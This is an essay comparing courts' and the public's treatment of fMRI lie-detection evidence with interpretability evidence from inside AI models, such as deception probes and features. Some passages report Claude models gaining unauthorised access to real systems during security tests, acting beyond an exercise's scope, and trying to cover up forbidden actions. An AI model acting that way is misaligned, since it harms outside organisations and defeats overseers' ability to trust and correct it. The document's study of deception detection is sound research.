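# Brain-scan evidence in courts and public opinion as a precedent for evidence from inside AI models

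## The comparison between brain scans and the inside of an AI model

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates which parts of the brain are active while a person does a task. Neuroscientists published the first human results from the now standard form of fMRI in 1992. In 2006, two companies set out to sell it as a lie detector. Lawyers offered fMRI results to US judges as proof that a client was telling the truth, but the judges refused to admit the scans. Around the same time, psychologists tested whether people believe an explanation more readily when it mentions the brain or comes with a picture of one.

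Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may meet both reactions. A language model computes with very long lists of numbers, and whoever runs the model can record them. Researchers use those records to try to work out what the model is computing, including whether it is producing an answer that it represents internally as false. These findings are evidence from inside a model, as distinct from evidence about what the model writes or does. A company, regulator or plaintiff could one day cite such evidence to claim that a model is or is not deceptive. The brain-scan episodes are a precedent for how the public and the courts might respond, but how good a precedent depends on how similar the two kinds of evidence are.

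### What fMRI measures

An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of neurons. Neurons store little oxygen, so when a region of the brain becomes more active, nearby vessels supply it with fresh blood. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for US judges, the scanner's signal is stronger where the blood carries more oxygen, and the supply of fresh blood can take several seconds to peak. The change in signal is small and variable, so experimenters repeat the same task many times to distinguish it from noise.

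Suppose a volunteer in a brain scanner sees pictures of faces alternating with pictures of places. Software divides the volunteer's brain into thousands of cubes called voxels, each a few cubic millimetres in size. For each voxel, it compares the signal several seconds after a face appeared with the signal several seconds after a place appeared. Where the signal for faces is higher by a statistically significant margin, the researchers infer that this part of the brain is involved in processing faces, and they colour it in on an anatomical picture. A bright patch in a published brain image is therefore the result of a statistical test, and it depends on what the experimenters chose to compare.

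Lie detection uses the same subtraction. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2013) describes the typical experiment, in which a participant answers some questions truthfully and others with lies, and the researchers subtract the map for truth from the map for lies. Several studies found that frontal and parietal areas were more active during the lies. The opposite subtraction usually shows no areas that are more active during the truthful answers, and most neuroscientists infer from this that lying takes extra effort. The final map also depends on how analysts align and smooth the data and how strict a threshold they set.

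A lie detector has to rely on reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental state, here lying, is present because a scan shows activity that often accompanies it. The frontal and parietal areas in question are also active during planning, attention and holding things in memory. Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues, a group of neuroscientists, judges and law professors, therefore write in their brief *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016) that it is impossible to infer a specific mental process from activity in a particular region alone.

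### What researchers read inside a neural network

A language model cuts a text into chunks called tokens, converts them into numbers and passes the numbers through many layers of artificial neurons, as Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes. The last layer yields the next token, and the process repeats. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are the model's activations. Researchers can copy activations exactly, whereas functional MRI measures blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, observe that although activations carry rich information, they are lists of raw numbers that are opaque to a human reader.

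Researchers can look inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to predict some property. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* has a small example. Researchers have a model with three neurons process cats in various contexts and average its activations, which might come to 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those three numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space. New activations are scored by how far they point in that direction, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 score 0.56 + 0 + 0.14, or 0.70, while activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.05 score about 0.10. A threshold between the two scores gives a crude cat detector.

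Researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples of both kinds, such as those with cats and those without. This is similar to the faces-and-places comparison. They can train a deception probe the same way, using honest and deceptive replies, but it has the same weakness as that comparison. If the deceptive replies in the training set also happen to be longer, the probe may have learned to detect length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that researchers need to consider carefully what they may conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

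A researcher using a probe picks the property in advance. To find features, an algorithm instead searches the activations for recurring patterns, and then people or another AI system look at what sets each pattern off and label it. Single neurons rarely work as features, because a model spreads its concepts across combinations of them. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Dario Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that his company, Anthropic, found over 30 million features in one mid-sized version of its model Claude, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic called its early results a "rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states, and the labels can indeed be imprecise. Astral Codex Ten notes that a feature researchers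 had labelled "God" could turn out to fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to the label.

Researchers can also change an activation and see how the model's output changes. Anthropic's staff amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a reading alone, because it shows that the pattern affects the model's output. fMRI only shows correlations, so neuroscientists who want to show that a region matters for lying have to use other methods, such as brain stimulation.

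### The brain scan in AI developers' own words

AI developers make the comparison themselves. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the aim of the research as "the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI" and its mature form as a "true 'MRI for AI'". He wanted to be able to give a state-of-the-art model a "brain scan", which he defined as "a checkup that has a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", and the first issues he listed were tendencies to lie or deceive. He said that turning a feature up or down was "almost like zapping a precise part of someone's brain". He said that he would bet strongly on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, reaching this point within five to ten years, and that Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He thought "AI MRI" was so undeveloped that a law requiring it would not yet make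 sense, since nobody could say what the law should require companies to do.

He is thinking of hospital scans, where a doctor does an MRI, prescribes a drug, then does another MRI to see how the treatment is going. These scans mostly show anatomy, such as a tumour or a bleed. Finding a tendency to lie is much closer to what the lie-detection companies advertised, which required inferring a state of mind from a physical signal. Readers who know MRI from their own medical care may also trust it to detect lies, a use in which scientists had very little confidence.

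Other writers have picked up the MRI comparison. *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI that No One Understands* (2025), a post on the law and technology blog e-Discovery Team, said that "early, still primitive versions of AI MRIs" already existed. The popular science site ZME Science described the AI MRI as Anthropic's "moonshot".

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year from trying to understand models fully towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. He also says that cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do create a need for "forensic investigation"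 and for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment", meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended. These investigations, he writes, "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted". The scan, which in 2025 was a check-up, had by the end of 2026 also become a way to investigate incidents, which is closer to the use that the courts refused.

### The precedent as an argument

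Someone who takes the brain-scan episodes as a warning about AI is making an argument with four steps.

1. Lay people credit brain evidence beyond its worth.
2. Courts refused brain-scan lie detection as unreliable.
3. Evidence from inside AI models resembles brain evidence in the respects that produced both results.
4. So a finding that a model is deceptive will be over-trusted by the public or kept out of court.

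The first step in the argument is a psychological claim about over-trust. People over-trust evidence when they give it more weight than its accuracy warrants, so great confidence in a test that is nearly always right is not over-trust. Detecting over-trust therefore usually requires knowing both how much weight people give the evidence and how accurate it is. Experiments on the "seductive allure" of brain explanations avoid having to measure accuracy by adding brain information that contributes nothing to an explanation and checking whether people rate the explanation more highly anyway. The argument assumes that they do and that pictures add to the effect, but both are empirical questions.

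In September 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of an fMRI lie test in a fraud case, *United States v. Semrau*. The court cited Rule 702, which requires expert evidence to be reliable, and Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead more than it helps. A month earlier, a Maryland judge had refused to admit a scan in Gary Smith's murder trial because the method lacked general acceptance among scientists. Daniel Langleben, whose 2002 experiment was among the first to pick out lies with fMRI, also urged caution. Langleben and Moriarty (2012) called testimony that a given witness is deceptive "a risky leap from existing data" until researchers had run proper clinical trials, which they wanted publicly funded. Courts have not banned brain evidence altogether, and structural scans, which show anatomy, are widely admissible at sentencing in the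 United States.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which contains two claims that could be true independently of each other. If the public over-trusts brain evidence, it is probably because of things like its scientific prestige, its pictures and the impression of looking straight into a mind. Courts rejected the scans for other reasons: nobody had established error rates, the lies in laboratory studies were told on instruction, and experts disagreed. A finding from inside a model could have the features that may cause over-trust without the weaknesses that concerned courts, as when a company shows the press a thoroughly tested probe as a glowing picture of "the lying part" of its model. It could also have those weaknesses without the public appeal, as when the result of a poorly tested probe appears as a single number in a technical appendix.

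Over-trusting evidence and excluding it are separate failures, and they usually happen in different places. A judge screens evidence before it reaches a jury, but nobody screens it before it reaches a newspaper or a legislator. The same finding might be accepted as proof of deception in the press and later be inadmissible in court. Excluding evidence is only a failure if the evidence was good enough to have helped.

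When judges decide whether to exclude evidence under Rule 403, they can consider the risk that jurors will trust it too much and be misled. If the experiments show that brain evidence misleads people less than judges suppose, this reason for excluding it becomes weaker, as does the same reason for excluding evidence from inside an AI model. Arguments for exclusion under Rule 702 would be unaffected.

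### Accusing a model and clearing one

The brain scans that judges refused as evidence were meant to clear someone, although the term "lie detector" and the early press coverage both suggested an accusation. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, a 2004 article, recounts that after Langleben's 2002 result people speculated about airport scanners that would pick out terrorists. In a 2009 child protection hearing, a parent accused of sexual abuse offered a scan to support a claim of innocence. The Smith scan was potentially exculpatory, and the National Academies describe the neuroimaging that parties offered in two cases in May 2010 as evidence of honesty.

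Both uses appear in Amodei's essay. He thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that autonomous AI is dangerous, which is an accuser's use. He also wants it to work like a test set, the held-back examples on which developers check a model after training. Training might reward a model for appearing well behaved, so he wants a check that is independent of training, and he warns against training models on the results because that would destroy the independence. Passing such a check would be evidence in a model's favour.

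Developers already face the question in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. Judging these incidents depends largely on whether the model was treating its target as real. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in one of the four earlier cases, the model raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of the blocks of its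 written reasoning. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, 79% of its answers described the target as built for the exercise, and the rest described a real machine that was still part of the exercise. Anthropic said it was less concerned about this case than about the other three, mainly because the model had first tried several times to quit the task.

That evidence came from the model's own words. A developer could offer a reading of the model's activations for the same purpose, and the company whose systems the model broke into could offer another reading to show the opposite. A lawyer interviewed by SC Media expects victims to file criminal complaints, so a court may eventually have to consider both readings.

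A probe's reading can be stronger evidence for one side than for the other. A hypothetical probe might flag 90 of every 100 deceptive replies (90% sensitivity) and pass 70 of every 100 honest ones (70% specificity). A flag would then be three times as probable if the reply is deceptive as if it is honest (90 against 30), and a pass would be seven times as probable if the reply is honest (70 against 10). Statisticians call these figures likelihood ratios. Here a flag is weak evidence of deception and a pass is noticeably better evidence of honesty, though other numbers could reverse this. Judging an accusation therefore requires knowing how often honest replies set off the probe, while judging a clearance requires knowing how often deceptive replies get past it and whether the developer trained the model against that same probe.

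## Do brain explanations and brain pictures persuade more than they should?

The belief that people over-trust brain evidence comes largely from two 2008 papers. The psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues added irrelevant remarks about the brain to explanations of human behaviour, and readers without expertise in neuroscience rated the bad explanations more highly. David McCabe and Alan Castel put a picture of a brain beside a news article, and readers agreed with the article more. Writers in medicine, education and forensic psychiatry later cited the picture result in stronger terms than McCabe and Castel had used. Other researchers have since mostly confirmed that irrelevant remarks about the brain have an effect, though a smaller one than it first seemed, and have mostly failed to find an effect of the picture.

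### What seductive allure is

To measure seductive allure, researchers write two versions of an explanation that are identical except that one includes a remark about the brain that adds nothing to the explanation. The allure is the average rating volunteers give the version with the remark, minus the average for the version without it. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the remarks in the original experiment were irrelevant mainly because they restated in neuroscience terms what the description of the behaviour had already told the reader. Some part of the brain is involved in everything people do, so learning which part it is does not explain why they do it.

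Experiments on brain pictures usually add a picture to a text that already refers to the brain, so they measure what the picture contributes beyond the words.

Confidence in brain evidence can be justified when the evidence is relevant. *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023), a review of the literature, mentions an experiment in which people judging whether a politician was unfit for office rated a brain scan as better evidence than cognitive tests. They were mistaken only if the scan was no better than the tests. The allure experiments use only worthless brain information, so they cannot measure how people treat brain evidence that is worth something, which is the kind a lawyer would want to put before a court.

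### Irrelevant text about the brain

Weisberg's 2008 team wrote four explanations for each of 18 findings from psychology. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves, which restates the finding without explaining it. The other two explanations were copies of these, with an added statement that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge.

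*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the 2008 study, in which 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rated how satisfying they found the explanations, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. The brain remark raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings, and it lowered their ratings of good explanations.

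In the blog post *Critiquing a Classic*, Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous writer on brain science, put the gain for bad explanations at about one point on the seven-point scale and thought it impossible to say whether that was a lot. Neuroskeptic admired the paper but had two larger objections. The versions with the brain remark were longer and more complex, so readers might have been responding to the length or complexity. The novices, students and experts also probably differed in ways other than their knowledge of neuroscience, such as age and education, so training was not necessarily what protected the experts.

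In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) showed more than 250 students and online workers a good and a bad explanation of the same finding and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. People chose the good explanation in 63.5% of trials when neither mentioned the brain, in 72.0% when both did, and in 51.7% when only the bad one did. Mentioning the brain only in the bad explanation therefore lowered the good one's share by about 12 percentage points compared with no mention at all, although people still chose it far more often than the third of the time expected from guessing. The students accounted for most of the drop. Of the written reasons that referred to the brain, 84% counted it in the explanation's favour.

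### Pictures of brains

In one of three experiments, McCabe and Castel showed readers invented studies, such as one concluding that watching television improves maths skills because both activities engage the temporal lobe. Readers found the research more credible when it came with a coloured brain image than with a bar chart. Martha Farah and Cayce Hook of the University of Pennsylvania objected in 2013 that the bar chart gave only the total activity in the temporal lobe, whereas the brain image showed that the active patches had similar shapes and positions in both tasks. The studies' argument depended on that similarity, so readers had a sound reason to give the image more weight.

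The largest effect came from an experiment about lie detection. Volunteers read a BBC article on brain scans and criminals, with or without a picture of activity in the frontal lobes, and then rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector. The picture raised agreement by 0.26 points, or 0.40 standard deviations. Half the readers also saw experts criticise the article's claims. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the raw data in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* and found that the picture had made more difference among readers who saw the criticism, the opposite of what one would expect. Each half had only 54 readers, so this may well have been chance.

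Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the picture effect and were surprised to have difficulty reproducing it. They ran the lie-detection experiment ten more times on 1,971 people, including online workers, university students, high-school students and members of the public. The picture's effect ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 points and was statistically significant in only one run. When pooled with McCabe and Castel's original data, the effect was 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. In three experiments with 988 people, Hook and Farah found that brain images had little or no effect on how people rated the quality of research. According to Weisberg and colleagues, a 2015 study by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant text about the brain made explanations seem better, and that adding a brain image to the text made no further difference.

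In the replications, readers who saw no picture averaged 2.77 on a scale whose midpoint is 2.5, so they already leaned towards agreeing that brain imaging can detect lies, despite scientists' doubts. Some of the over-trust may therefore come from the news story itself, and an experiment in which both groups read the story cannot measure the story's effect. Criticism may change agreement more than pictures do. Among online workers who saw no picture, agreement averaged about 2.9 when the article stood alone and about 2.6 when it came with an extra 100 words of expert criticism, a gap roughly four times the picture's pooled effect. But these were separate experiments, and when McCabe and Castel varied the criticism within one experiment, it made no difference to agreement.

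Michael and colleagues wondered whether the public had become sceptical of neuroscience since 2008. If so, irrelevant brain text should have lost its persuasive power too, so they reran Weisberg's experiment five times. Bad explanations with brain text still scored higher, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale when pooled with the original result (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). That is less than half the gain that Neuroskeptic read off the first experiment, but it is clearly above zero. Michael and colleagues suggested that the picture might add little because the article's text already discussed the brain, leaving little room for further persuasion. They also speculated that a scan of the frontal lobes means no more than an ink blot to someone who does not know where the frontal lobes are.

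Farah called the belief that brain pictures dazzle people an "amazingly persistent meme". She and Hook thought it had lasted partly because it is plausible that attractive, high-tech images would persuade people, and partly because behavioural scientists who felt that brain imaging was taking their funding had a reason to like it. Neuroskeptic had similarly warned readers of the 2008 text experiment about the allure of "that which confirms what we already thought we knew".

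### How large the effect is

Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants, all of them lay people or students without a degree in a relevant field. They measured each effect using Hedges' *g*, the difference between the average ratings with and without brain information, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a small correction for small samples. The average was 0.25. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader who saw brain information would give a higher rating than a random reader who didn't about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if brain information had no effect.

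The results varied a great deal. The effect in a new experiment of this kind would probably fall between −0.22 and 0.72 (the prediction interval), so brain information could have a negative effect in some kinds of experiment. Bennett and McLaughlin removed eight outliers before comparing groups of experiments, to make the groups easier to tell apart.

| Experiments included | Average effect (*g*) |
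| --- | --- |
| All 60 | 0.25 |
| The 52 left after removing outliers | 0.20 |
| Each volunteer saw material both with and without brain information | 0.28 |
| Each volunteer saw only one kind | 0.18 |
| Each volunteer saw only one kind, and rated satisfaction, quality or their own understanding | 0.28 |
| Each volunteer saw only one kind, and rated how convinced they were | 0.09 |

Brain pictures have a larger effect when people can compare versions with and without them. In a 2013 experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, a brain picture raised ratings by half a standard deviation when volunteers had first seen a version without one, and made no difference when the picture came first. People rarely see both versions of a news story. Bennett and McLaughlin think a courtroom may be an exception, because one side may offer brain evidence when the other does not.

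Irrelevant brain information makes people more satisfied and makes them feel they understand more, but it barely changes whether they agree with the claim. The effect on agreement was *g* = 0.09, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw the brain information would agree more than one who did not about 53 times in 100. The researchers had not planned to compare types of question and noticed the difference only after seeing the data. In a 2014 experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, neuroscience raised readers' own estimate of their understanding by 0.94 standard deviations, but it did not make them more convinced or better at noticing a flaw in the study. Effects were also stronger on satisfaction than on the verdicts and sentences of mock jurors, though the mock-juror experiments have their own problems.

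Of the 18 experiments behind the 0.09 figure, 11 are McCabe and Castel's lie-detection experiment and its ten replications, all of which tested pictures. The finding that brain information hardly convinces people therefore rests largely on the same data as the finding that pictures hardly work. The other seven experiments gave effects between −0.08 and 0.12, which suggests that the figure would stay low without those 11. Few experiments have tested whether irrelevant brain text, as opposed to pictures, changes what people believe about something they care about.

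The average of 0.25 could also be too high, because small experiments with null results were scarce in the data, which suggests that some were never published. Bennett and McLaughlin knew of four unpublished studies, including one of their own, and only one of the four had found a significant effect. The average could instead be too low, because they combined the good and bad explanations in each experiment, and several researchers have found that brain text helps mainly the bad ones. If so, the average understates the effect on the explanations that most need scrutiny. Bennett and McLaughlin found no significant decline in the effect over the 15 years since the first papers.

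### Who is susceptible

The experts in the 2008 study were too few and too different from the other volunteers to settle whether training protects people. Väth and colleagues, at the German Primate Center in Göttingen, tested this in a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data. They used slightly edited versions of all 18 findings from 2008, in German and English, and recruited 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high-school diploma to postdocs and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Each person saw up to four findings, one for each combination of a good or bad explanation with or without brain information.

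Brain information raised ratings of explanations among people with less expertise, and the gain shrank as expertise rose. Experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained brain information. In contrast to the 2008 study, the team found no significant sign that brain information helped bad explanations more than good ones. They had planned for 1,000 participants but stopped early for lack of time, and the smaller sample made such a difference harder to detect.

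Their other data come from a lecture course for biology and biochemistry students taught by Julia Fischer, the senior member of the team. In nearly every year from 2008 to 2022, she had her students rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to +2 before telling them what the exercise was about. Among the 887 students, the brain remark lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. The drop for the good explanation is the opposite of the allure effect, which people with this level of training had shown in other experiments.

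One possible reason is the choice of finding. In the online experiment, ratings differed between findings about as much as they did between good and bad explanations, and Väth and colleagues recommend checking the material more closely before using it. The classroom data also varied so much from year to year that the pattern became clear only after about 400 students, so a single class of 50 could have given a very different result. The choice of material is also a reason for caution about the picture replications, since all ten used the same article.

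The small gap between the ratings of good and bad explanations is perhaps more worrying than the allure of neuroscience. In the online experiment, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3, although the bad ones didn't explain anything. Even some experts rated bad explanations 2 or 3.

### Why brain information appeals

The cause matters for the comparison with AI. A claim about a model's internals may be long, technical and full of small components, but it does not mention a brain, so an effect specific to brains would not carry over.

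The simplest possible reason brain information persuades people is that it makes explanations longer. Weisberg and colleagues tested this in 2015 by writing short and long versions of explanations with and without brain information, padding the plain ones with superfluous psychology and trimming the brain ones. Brain information raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, length raised it from 0.12 to 0.34, and the two effects were independent. People prefer longer explanations about as strongly as they prefer ones with brain information, but length does not account for the appeal of brain information.

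The same team then asked whether technical terms were responsible. Some volunteers read about "brain scans" and a "visual area", others about fMRI scans and the parietal lobe. Both kinds of explanation beat explanations with no neuroscience by a similar margin, so the technical terms added nothing beyond the mention of a brain. For one of the findings the team used, the brain information made no difference. It was in a separate sentence, and several volunteers remarked that it had nothing to do with the rest. However, Väth and colleagues always put the brain information in a separate sentence and still found an effect among less expert readers, so separating it does not reliably prevent the effect.

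Another possibility is that people like explanations in terms of smaller parts or more basic processes, whatever the subject. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, arranged six fields in a hierarchy with social science at the top, followed by psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They wrote explanations that either stayed within a field or added irrelevant information from the field below it. One explanation attributed the faster head-bobbing of male anole lizards near another male to territorial behaviour. The added information was that aggressive behaviour goes with higher levels of testosterone, which does not explain the head-bobbing any better.

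On a scale from −3 to +3, the 259 volunteers rated explanations with lower-level information 1.26 on average and those without it 1.04. The preference was strongest when neuroscience was added to psychology, the only case where it was statistically significant on its own. For physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience it was marginal. For social science, people preferred explanations without added psychology. Volunteers also rated neuroscience above physics on a combined score for rigour, difficulty and prestige, so their regard for a science could explain some of the pattern, along with a preference for explanations in terms of smaller parts.

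In *Three Preregistered Tests of the Reductive Allure Effect* (2025), psychologists at Gettysburg College could not reproduce this general version of the effect in three online experiments, even though they used similar and in some cases identical materials. They concluded that the effect may not be as strong as researchers had thought. A preference for lower-level detail is therefore a weak basis for predicting how people will respond to new kinds of technical explanation, including explanations of AI.

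Weisberg and colleagues suggested a possible reason for the effect that would limit it to explanations of the mind. Many people intuitively think of mind and body as separate, even if they would deny it when asked. When told about an imaginary machine that copies a person down to the last cell, people more readily expect the copy to have the same scars than the same memories. Someone with that intuition may be surprised, and therefore impressed, that a mental state shows up in a brain. But Bennett and McLaughlin note that people who hold such beliefs more strongly are hardly more susceptible to the effect.

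Prior belief also matters. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about a hypothetical neuroscience study. People judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the outcome agreed with their beliefs, but judged the same study poorly when it contradicted them. Weisberg and colleagues point out that nobody in these experiments read a version without neuroscience, so the experiments cannot show how much the neuroscience contributed, and people may well treat any unwelcome evidence this way. Still, the results suggest that people don't simply believe whatever comes with a brain scan. Someone who thinks a defendant guilty could dismiss a scan that clears him and accept the same kind of scan when it incriminates him. The experiments on irrelevant text would not reveal this, because few people have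 strong feelings about topics such as why lizards bob their heads.

The most recent explanation comes from *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025). Across nine experiments with 6,698 people, jargon made explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand, because lay people assumed it filled a gap in an otherwise incomplete explanation. This fits the 2008 pattern for bad explanations, since a circular explanation has an obvious gap where the reason should be and a good one does not.

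This explanation fits less well with the finding that plain mentions of the brain worked as well as technical ones. Both could be true if "a brain scan shows that the visual area is involved" already leads most readers to assume that experts understand the mechanism. That is a guess, and nobody has tested it against the alternatives. Of the proposed causes, this one would carry over most easily to AI, because a reader who hears that a deception feature was active in a model's middle layers also has to assume that the phrase stands for a worked-out explanation.

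### What reduces the error

In the jargon research, having people try to write their own explanation reduced the inflated ratings they gave to poor explanations with jargon. It also made them more accurate about how well they could explain the phenomenon themselves. This is probably because people who try to say why something happens have to look for the missing step, and then find that the technical term does not supply it.

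Bennett and McLaughlin conclude that people need at least an undergraduate degree in a relevant subject to be protected, and that scientists from other fields are still susceptible. A little training may make people more susceptible. Weisberg and colleagues report that students taking a neuroscience course in 2008 were more attracted to irrelevant brain information than students from the introductory psychology pool. In 2015, undergraduates were twice as likely as online workers to cite the brain as a point in an explanation's favour. General ability offers little protection, since scores on tests of reflective thinking and logical reasoning did not predict who would be swayed by irrelevant brain information.

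A judge or a journalist could try to explain a finding themselves in a few minutes, which takes less effort than earning a degree. This exercise helps with explanations, but a lie-detection result comes as a verdict. Someone who tries to write down why a bright patch in the frontal lobe means that a witness is lying will soon notice how much of the explanation is missing, but will not learn how often the scan is wrong.

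## Does brain evidence change verdicts and sentences?

Unlike volunteers rating an explanation of the curse of knowledge, jurors have to decide whether to convict a particular person, while weighing other evidence and hearing lawyers argue about all of it. Psychologists have tried to approximate this with mock trials, in which volunteers read a short account of a criminal case, with or without brain evidence, and then choose a verdict or a sentence. In one of these experiments, a brain-scan lie test raised the share of guilty verdicts by about half, but the increase disappeared once a lawyer challenged the test. In most of the others, brain evidence either helped the defendant somewhat or made no difference, and pictures of the brain rarely had any effect beyond that of the expert's words.

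### Persuasive or over-persuasive

Lawyers offer evidence to persuade, so a scan that changes verdicts may simply be good evidence. Rule 403 is concerned with evidence that moves jurors further than its content justifies. In *The Impact of Neuroimages in the Sentencing Phase of Capital Trials*, Saks, Schweitzer and colleagues (2014) write that brain images would be "serious candidates for exclusion" if, for example, they routinely persuaded jurors while adding little or nothing to what a witness could explain in words.

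A researcher who knows how accurate a test is can calculate how much its result should change a juror's estimate of guilt. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 50% chance that a defendant is guilty, and a lie test flags 80% of liars and passes 80% of truth-tellers. If the test flags the defendant's denial, the juror should raise that estimate to 80%, because the result is four times as likely if the defendant is lying as if he is telling the truth. A juror who goes to 99% trusts the test too much, and one who goes only to 55% trusts it too little.

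A large change in verdicts is not enough to show that jurors over-trust a test. Suppose jurors convict only when they are at least 75% sure of guilt. Twelve jurors who start at 50% will all acquit without the test. If the test justifies raising their confidence to 75% or more, they will all convict with it, although each of them has used it correctly.

The accuracy of the evidence in a mock trial is rarely known, so researchers compare the same testimony with and without a brain picture, or a brain-scan lie test with another lie test. If the picture adds no information, or the other test is just as accurate, any extra persuasion from the brain evidence is over-persuasion.

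### Brain-scan lie tests

McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011), in *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision‐Making*, gave 330 people a summary of a murder trial. According to Jarrett (2011), in *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence*, the volunteers were Colorado State University undergraduates and the summary was two pages long. The defendant was accused of killing his estranged wife and her lover. In some versions, a lie test indicated that he was lying when he denied it. The test was a polygraph, a thermal camera that measured the temperature of his face, or fMRI, with testimony that frontal areas of his brain were more active during the denial than during truthful answers.

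Of those who read about the fMRI test, 76% thought the defendant guilty, compared with 47% to 53% of those who read about another lie test or none. They were also more likely to name the lie test as important to their decision. In another version, cross-examination raised doubts about whether fMRI can detect lies, and guilty verdicts fell to the level of the group that had read about no lie test.

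This experiment is the best evidence that jurors might over-trust a brain scan, because the volunteers gave weight to the scan but almost none to the polygraph or the thermal camera. Unless fMRI was a much better lie detector than the polygraph, which nobody had shown for real defendants, they gave the scan too much weight or the polygraph too little. They may have given the polygraph too little, since many people have heard that polygraphs are unreliable. The experiment can't show which test they misjudged.

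Only one other experiment here tested brain-scan lie evidence on jurors. In *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Jury Decision Making* (2015), people gave verdicts individually and in groups. The verdicts differed between the two settings, but in both, jurors favoured acquittal more with fMRI evidence than with other lie tests. So brain-scan lie evidence does not always lead to more convictions.

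### Pictures and testimony

In most mock trials, the brain evidence concerns damage or disorder, and the defence offers it as an excuse. The lawyer may argue that the defendant was legally insane or could not form the intent the crime requires.

Schweitzer, Saks and colleagues (2011), in *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense*, tested a defense based on lack of intent in four experiments on a nationally representative sample of 1,476 people eligible for jury service. A neuroscientist testified that damage to the defendant's frontal lobe had left him unable to form the necessary intent, and some volunteers also saw the scan. Adding the scan did not change verdicts, recommended sentences or judgments of blame. Neuroscientific testimony convinced volunteers, more than a clinical psychologist's testimony did, that the defendant was less able to control himself, but it did not change their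 verdicts. This suggests that jurors can accept a claim about the brain without accepting the legal conclusion the lawyer draws from it.

Schweitzer and Saks also ran an experiment on the insanity defence with 1,170 people. Fewer people chose a guilty verdict when they had a brain scan and a neurologist's testimony about damage to the defendant's frontal lobe than when they had only the lawyer's argument and the family's account of the defendant's childhood. The testimony reduced guilty verdicts just as much without the scan. According to The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, Schweitzer and Saks concluded that jurors are persuaded by the neuroscience evidence as a whole.

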